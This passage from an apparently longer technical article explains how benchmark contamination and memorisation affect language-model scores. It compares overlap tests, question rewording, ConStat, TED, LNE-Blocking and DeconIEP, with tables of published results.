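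Translated items are an extreme case of memorisation without matching text. A Chinese answer and an English one share almost nothing except numbers and symbols, so if a model learned the solution in Chinese and answers in English, its wording may not resemble the benchmark's English reference.

Comparing answers from before and after contamination would show that something had changed. In the arithmetic example, the clean answer, "first divide the total by three", shares two words in order with the memorised one, for a score of 2/6. But a change of style could also produce a score that low, so the tester would need the reworded text from the training data to recognise the answer as memorised.

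Held-out items don't solve this problem, because accuracy on MuSR rose about equally on seen and unseen items. If overlap also rose equally on both, the test would attribute the whole rise in overlap to style. MuSR also supplies only the correct choice, not a worked solution to compare with. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the worked reasoning that Olmo learned in the first experiment.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are also difficult to test for contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* reports that two detectors based on generated text averaged AUROCs of only 50% to 57% on four contaminated models.

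Anand therefore advises treating a negative result as weak evidence. A search by meaning, like the one on Olmo's data, can find duplicates that string tests miss, but only when the developer has released the training data.

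## What overlap scores say about capability

Even a perfect overlap test, which would find every recited answer, wouldn't show whether the model could have answered those questions without having seen them, because a model can memorise an answer and also be able to work it out. To learn about capability, the tester also needs to know whether each answer is right and whether the model still succeeds when the question changes.

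### Wording and correctness together

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High overlap with the reference | The model recited the answer, or solved a problem whose solution has one natural wording | The model recited the answer with a slip, repeated the question's wording, or recited the answer to a different question |
| Low overlap with the reference | The model worked it out, guessed, or learned it from a reworded copy | The model couldn't solve the problem and didn't recite the answer |

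A right answer with high overlap is poor evidence of capability, because a model that has memorised the answer will produce it whether or not it could solve the problem. For the same reason, the answer isn't evidence that the model lacks the capability.

A wrong answer with high overlap can be better evidence of recitation than a correct one. If a long solution matches the reference except for one digit, the model probably didn't arrive at that wording independently. This doesn't apply to short answers that repeat the question, as in the earlier example about red blood cells. The most revealing case is when a model gives the benchmark's original answer to a question that was changed to make that answer wrong.

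Right answers with low overlap are the best evidence of capability, especially when the question requires a long derivation. But the model may have learned the solution from a semantic duplicate, and on a multiple-choice question it may have guessed.

A model that gives a wrong answer with low overlap has failed on that attempt, but it may still have trained on the item. Schaeffer and colleagues' heavily contaminated models gave many such answers at a temperature of 1.

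Suppose a model has memorised 40 of a benchmark's 100 answers and, without recall, could solve half of the memorised questions and half of the others. It scores 70% by reciting 40 answers and solving 30 of the other 60 questions. Counting the recited answers as failures would give 30%, which is too low because the model could have solved 20 of those questions without recall. Leaving them out gives 30 out of 60, or 50%, which matches the share of questions it can solve.

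Leaving out high-overlap answers works only if they are all memorised. Suppose the model correctly works out 30 of the 60 questions it has not memorised, or 50%. If 10 of those 30 answers match the reference because they have one natural wording, the tester will drop them too, and the estimate falls to 20 out of 50, or 40%. The memorised questions may also be easier or harder than the rest, in which case the remaining questions no longer represent the benchmark.

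### Changing the question

Another approach is to alter the question and see whether the model still answers it correctly. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment using MATH problems with changed wording and numbers, models trained on up to 316 copies of the originals solved at most 2 of the 5,000 altered problems.

The uncontaminated models did no better, so the models had almost no capability that contamination could have masked. The experiment provides little evidence about a model that can already solve, say, 60% of such problems. That model might score 100% on the original test and 60% on the altered one, and the tester would then have to separate capability from memorisation.

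Rewording doesn't always remove the gain either. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, fine-tuned larger models on general instructions mixed with leaked items from MMLU or TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Each leaked item appeared three times. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights:

| Test items | MMLU, clean | MMLU, contaminated | TruthfulQA, clean | TruthfulQA, contaminated |
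| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaked items | 57.6 | 92.1 | 47.4 | 98.6 |
| Leaked items, reworded | 56.5 | 90.1 | 46.7 | 98.1 |
| Other items from the same benchmark | 54.9 | 66.9 | 45.2 | 92.8 |

Contamination raised accuracy on the reworded items almost as much as on the originals, so a tester who relied on rewording would have mistaken nearly all of the gain for capability. As with Singh's adapters, the models only had to pick an option, which probably makes the gain more likely to carry over to reworded items.

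*LogitTrace* (2025) describes a more extreme case. A model correctly answered a problem and a reworded version of it, then gave the right answer with full reasoning when the prompt contained only a few keywords. The paper attributes this to direct recall. The example doesn't rule out capability, since a capable model might sometimes guess the missing parts of a standard problem from its keywords, but it shows that a right answer to a reworded question can come from memory.

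Changing the numbers in a problem is a stricter test, because the memorised answer is then wrong. But it can understate how well a model would do on an unfamiliar problem, because the familiar wording may trigger the memorised answer. Wei and colleagues found signs of this with WinoGrande, a benchmark of fill-in-the-gap sentences in which changing a word or two can change the right answer. After pretraining on some of these sentences, their models did worse on slightly changed versions of them than on sentences they had never seen.

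Dong and colleagues altered HumanEval by replacing its function names and formats, translating the instructions into German, French and Chinese, and changing the example tests. The score of ChatGPT's June 2023 version fell from 61% to 43%, and that of the November version from 72% to 47%. Memorisation may explain part of the fall, but so may the translation, since ChatGPT could have been worse at following instructions in those languages. Testing an uncontaminated model on both the original and altered benchmarks would have shown how much harder the altered one was. Both ChatGPT versions could still solve many of the altered problems.

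### Reciting riddles and solving them

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) compared overlap and capability in current models. The researchers collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is simply that a night has passed.

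Nine models answered each riddle ten times, without extended reasoning. They averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. The 100 human participants did better on the altered riddles, averaging 80.5%, than on the genuine ones, where they averaged 50.5%. On the altered riddles, 90.8% of the models' errors came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

The researchers measured memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asking for the rest word for word, a test they adapted from Wu and colleagues. They counted a completion as near-verbatim if its ROUGE-L was at least 0.8. They had also tried giving 60% of the text, but that often left only a stock ending to complete, such as "How is that possible?"

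| Model | Near-verbatim completions | Accuracy, genuine riddles | Accuracy, altered riddles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
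| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

The models that completed more riddles also solved more of the genuine ones. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was 0.88. Fascendini and colleagues take this as a sign that the models retrieved answers instead of reasoning.

Model strength could produce the same correlation. Larger models tend to memorise more text and to be better at solving problems, so the strongest models could top both rankings even if no model ever used a memorised answer. With only nine models, several from the same companies, comparing models cannot reliably separate the two explanations.

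Model strength alone doesn't explain the results on the altered riddles well, though. Stronger models should do better on those too, but in the table the rank correlation between completions and accuracy on the altered riddles is about −0.38. With nine models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance, and leaving out Gemini 3.1 Pro would change it to about −0.88.

Comparing individual riddles provides better evidence. Fascendini and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows for some models being more accurate overall and some riddles being easier. For each increase of one standard deviation in a completion's ROUGE-L, the odds of solving the genuine riddle rose by 43%, and the odds of solving its altered version fell by 24%. That fall would lower a 50% chance of solving an altered riddle to about 43%. A model's general ability can't easily explain why recalling a riddle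 would help with one version and hurt with the other.

The completion test measures recall of the question, not the answer. Some altered riddles are odd questions, such as what to call a fly with wings, and "How is this possible?" suggests a trick even when there isn't one. The fall in accuracy may partly reflect how the models interpreted the questioner's intent.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each recited 13 of the 30 riddles, but one solved 86% of the altered versions and the other 35%. A tester could not have predicted this difference from their completions alone.

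### Memorising an item without benefiting from it

Memorisation doesn't always raise a score. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) separated memorisation from its effect on scores in early experiments with BERT, a 2018 model that learns by filling in hidden words. They pretrained BERT on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled examples from several classification benchmarks, including half of the test items. One benchmark was SST-5, in which the model rates the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale. They then fine-tuned the model on the benchmark's ordinary training set and tested it on both halves of the test items.

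They defined two measures:

- Memorisation is the model's accuracy at filling in the hidden label of seen items, minus its accuracy on unseen items, before fine-tuning.
- Exploitation is its accuracy at the actual task on seen items, minus its accuracy on unseen items, after fine-tuning.

With 200 copies of the SST-5 data, memorisation reached 60 percentage points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, memorisation was 15 points but exploitation was below 1 point. The model could recall some of the labels when filling in blanks but apparently no longer used them after fine-tuning.

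When the contaminated data came in the first third of pretraining, exploitation reached 17 points, higher than memorisation. The model had retained useful information about the items that the fill-in test didn't detect. When the data came at the end, memorisation remained fairly high but there was no exploitation.

Overlap with the reference is closer to the first measure, and the gap in accuracy between seen and held-out items is the second. A tester therefore can't calculate from a rise in overlap how many points contamination added to the score. The two measures may differ less for current models, which usually answer benchmark questions without being fine-tuned on the task. If a model reproduces a whole worked solution from memory, including the final answer, it scores on the item by recalling it.

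Exploitation also doesn't mean that a model has improved at the task. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, a single copy of the test items in pretraining was enough to raise accuracy on some benchmarks. Contamination didn't improve accuracy on unseen items, apart from small gains on two benchmarks.

### Scores that don't carry over

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) proposes ignoring the training data and looking only at results. It calls a model contaminated if, relative to other models, the model scores significantly higher on a benchmark than on a comparable one. This differs from the usual meaning of contamination, so "inflation" is a clearer name for what it measures.

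The comparable benchmark may simply be harder, so a lower score on it proves nothing. ConStat corrects for this with a set of reference models:

1. Test the reference models and the suspected model on both benchmarks.
2. Find where the suspected model would rank among the reference models on the comparable benchmark.
3. Look up the score that goes with that rank on the original benchmark. This is the expected score.
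4. Subtract the expected score from the actual one.

In Dekoninck and colleagues' illustration, a model scores 60% on the comparable benchmark. Reference models of that rank score about 37% on the original benchmark, but this model scores 72%, an estimated inflation of 35 points. In practice, the method fits a smooth curve through the reference models' scores and uses bootstrapping to estimate how much the result depends on the choice of models and questions.

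The comparable benchmark determines what kind of inflation the test can find. A reworded version reveals gains tied to the exact text. New questions of the same kind reveal gains tied to the particular items. A different benchmark for the same skill, such as MathQA in place of GSM8K, also reveals gains that come from learning patterns specific to one benchmark.

To validate ConStat, the researchers fine-tuned models on half of a benchmark and used the other half to measure the true inflation. ConStat's estimates, based on new questions, explained 94% of the variation in the true values. The method detected 98% of the contaminated models, compared with 71% for the best older method. On GSM8K, the estimated inflation was on average 2.3 times as large with new questions as with reworded ones, which is further evidence that models keep part of the gain when only the wording changes.

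Among released models, Dekoninck and colleagues used the method to find about 8 points of inflation for Mistral 7B on GSM8K and for Llama 3 70B on ARC-Challenge. Comparisons with a different benchmark are harder to interpret. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, seemed to have 39 points of inflation on GSM8K when its performance there was compared with its performance on MathQA. They suspect the format is the cause, because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning and their MathQA test required an immediate choice.

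ConStat is better suited than an overlap test to judging capability, because it measures whether a model's success carries over to other questions. The two can disagree without either being wrong. A model that recites many answers it could have worked out anyway will have high overlap but little score inflation, while a model trained on reworded items may have low overlap and a lot of inflation.

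This method only measures inflation relative to the reference models. If they all trained on the benchmark to a similar degree, the expected score will be too high and the estimate of inflation too low. Tests with new questions of the same kind also fail to detect gains that spread across a benchmark. The contaminated Llama 3 model in the earlier table scored 92.8% on TruthfulQA items it had never seen, so a test with new TruthfulQA-style questions would detect little inflation. Whether that gain is capability depends on whether it extends to other tests of truthfulness.

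### Filtering out answers that look memorised

Some researchers have tried to keep using leaked benchmarks by estimating what a contaminated model would have scored without the contamination. TED, Dong and colleagues' companion to CDD, samples 50 answers to each question and removes any within two token edits of the model's greedy answer. It then removes duplicates and computes the share of the remaining answers that are correct.

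These are the results for one model as it trained on the test items more times:

| Times trained on each item | Uncorrected score | Score with TED |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 21.9% | 20.9% |
| 1 | 25.7% | 24.1% |
| 7 | 55.3% | 36.4% |
| 14 | 84.6% | 32.1% |
| 20 | 93.0% | 30.8% |

At 20 exposures, TED removed 87% of the inflation. At 7 exposures it removed only 57%, probably because the model had memorised many answers only loosely, so its samples differed from the greedy answer by more than two tokens.

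TED can easily remove correct answers that the model did not memorise. Suppose a clean model assigns high probability to one solution for a simple function, and 40 of its 50 samples are correct near-copies of the greedy answer. The other ten are all different, and four of them are correct. The true success rate is 44 out of 50, or 88%, but TED removes the near-copies and reports 4 out of 10, or 40%. If all 50 samples are near-copies, TED has no samples left to score.

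When the greedy answer is wrong, TED removes wrong answers and can raise the score. This partly offsets the effect of removing correct answers, which may be one reason the clean model's score fell by only one point. The model also solved fewer than a quarter of the problems, so TED had few confident correct answers to remove. A stronger model's score could fall by many more points on a benchmark of short functions.

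### Blocking the likeliest tokens

LNE-Blocking makes the model produce a different answer instead of discarding the ones it gave. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *LNE-Blocking*, describe these steps:

1. Generate an answer by greedy decoding and compute the average entropy of the model's token probabilities. Entropy measures uncertainty, and is zero when the model is certain of the next token.
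2. Use the entropy to decide how many tokens to block. The lower the entropy, the more tokens the method blocks, up to a maximum of 4 for HumanEval and 7 for GSM8K.
3. Generate the answer again. At each of the first few positions, forbid the likeliest token and take the next likeliest.
4. Continue with ordinary greedy decoding, and grade the new answer.

The number of blocked tokens is

n = round(maximum × (1 − average entropy / 2)).

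With an average entropy of 0.2 on GSM8K, for example, n is 7 × 0.9 = 6.3, which rounds to 6.

Hou and colleagues used ROUGE-L to check that blocking moved the model away from memorised text. As contamination increased, the greedy answers overlapped more with the references, and it took more blocking to reduce the overlap with the memorised answer. Lower overlap alone doesn't show that the new answer reflects capability, since nonsense would also have low overlap.

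They compared their method, LNE-Blocking, with TED on models that they or Dong and colleagues had contaminated. The table gives percentage scores for the most heavily contaminated models. The clean scores differ between the methods because TED uses sampled answers and LNE-Blocking uses greedy ones.

| Model and benchmark | Method | Clean | Contaminated | Contaminated, corrected | Clean, corrected |
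| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeGen 6B, HumanEval | TED | 12.2 | 83.6 | 21.1 | 10.6 |
| | LNE-Blocking | 16.5 | 91.3 | 11.7 | 7.3 |
| CodeLlama 7B, HumanEval | TED | 21.8 | 80.8 | 37.5 | 20.5 |
| | LNE-Blocking | 31.1 | 87.0 | 27.1 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | TED | 32.9 | 94.7 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
| | LNE-Blocking | 34.8 | 93.6 | 30.5 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | TED | 71.9 | 99.5 | 5.0 | 70.4 |
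| | LNE-Blocking | 55.5 | 99.3 | 48.8 | 47.5 |

TED failed badly on Llama 3.1 with GSM8K, where it turned a score of 99.5% into 5%, although the clean model scored 71.9%. Almost every sample was a memorised correct answer, so the few that survived the filter were mostly failures. (For GSM8K, Hou and colleagues had TED discard samples within 50 edits of the greedy answer, after searching for the threshold that worked best.)

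LNE-Blocking came much closer to the clean scores, but it also removed real capability. It cut the clean Llama 3.1's score on GSM8K from 55.5% to 47.5%, so at least 14% of that model's correct answers became wrong. For CodeGen, the figure was at least 56%. Low entropy can mean that the model has memorised the answer or that the problem is easy for it, and the method blocks tokens in both cases.

After blocking, 39.6% of the programs from the heavily contaminated model had syntax or indentation errors, compared with 8.5% for the clean model without blocking. Hou and colleagues consider the effect on coherence minimal, but it is large enough to distort the corrected score. That score can be close to the clean model's because leftover memorisation raises it while broken code lowers it. In their later item-by-item comparison, described above, the average was nearly perfect despite large errors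 in both directions.

It might be fairer to apply LNE-Blocking to every model in a comparison. In three of the four cases above, the corrected contaminated model scored within 1.3 points of the corrected clean one. The results might still rank the models correctly, even though they would no longer estimate the models' normal scores.

### Steering a model towards an earlier version

Chai and colleagues alter the model's input slightly, leaving the question's wording and the decoding rule unchanged. A language model converts each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Their method, DeconIEP, trains a small network to change each of these numbers by at most 0.001, so that the contaminated model's output probabilities resemble those of a reference model, usually the version from before the suspect fine-tuning. Training uses 400 benchmark items that aren't in the test. During the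 test, the network adjusts each question's embeddings and the model answers as usual.

These are the accuracies, in per cent, on leaked items that had appeared three times in the fine-tuning data:

| Model and benchmark | Clean | Contaminated | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, TruthfulQA | 28.7 | 97.6 | 53.3 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 45.1 | 89.2 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 55.5 | 97.6 | 62.0 |
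| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 67.0 | 90.5 | 78.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 47.4 | 98.6 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 57.6 | 92.1 | 74.1 |

DeconIEP removed between 51% and 98% of the inflation. TED did much worse in most of these tests, leaving Llama 3 at 96.6% on TruthfulQA. That isn't surprising, since these benchmarks are multiple-choice and TED relies on differences between long answers.

Chai and colleagues checked each corrected model for damage by testing it on the benchmark that hadn't leaked, where accuracy fell by 0.9 to 4.1 points. Allowing larger corrections removed more inflation but did more damage. For Llama 3 contaminated with MMLU, raising the limit on correction size from 0.001 to 0.01 reduced the remaining gap to the clean score from 16.5 points to 3.2, but increased the loss on the other benchmark from 4.1 points to 10.2.

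The method can't distinguish memorisation from other things the model learned during fine-tuning. Suppose the reference model scores 50% on a benchmark, training on other mathematics problems would raise this to 60%, and leaked items raise it to 90%. The corrected score should be 60%, but a network that perfectly imitated the reference model would lower it to 50%, removing correct answers that the model had learned to work out.

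Chai and colleagues trained their clean models only on general instructions. If that training barely changed the benchmark score, their experiments couldn't distinguish a correction that recovers the clean model's score from one that recovers the reference model's. A stronger test would be to fine-tune a model on new problems that improve its ability, keep the benchmark out of the training data, and check whether the improvement remains after the correction.
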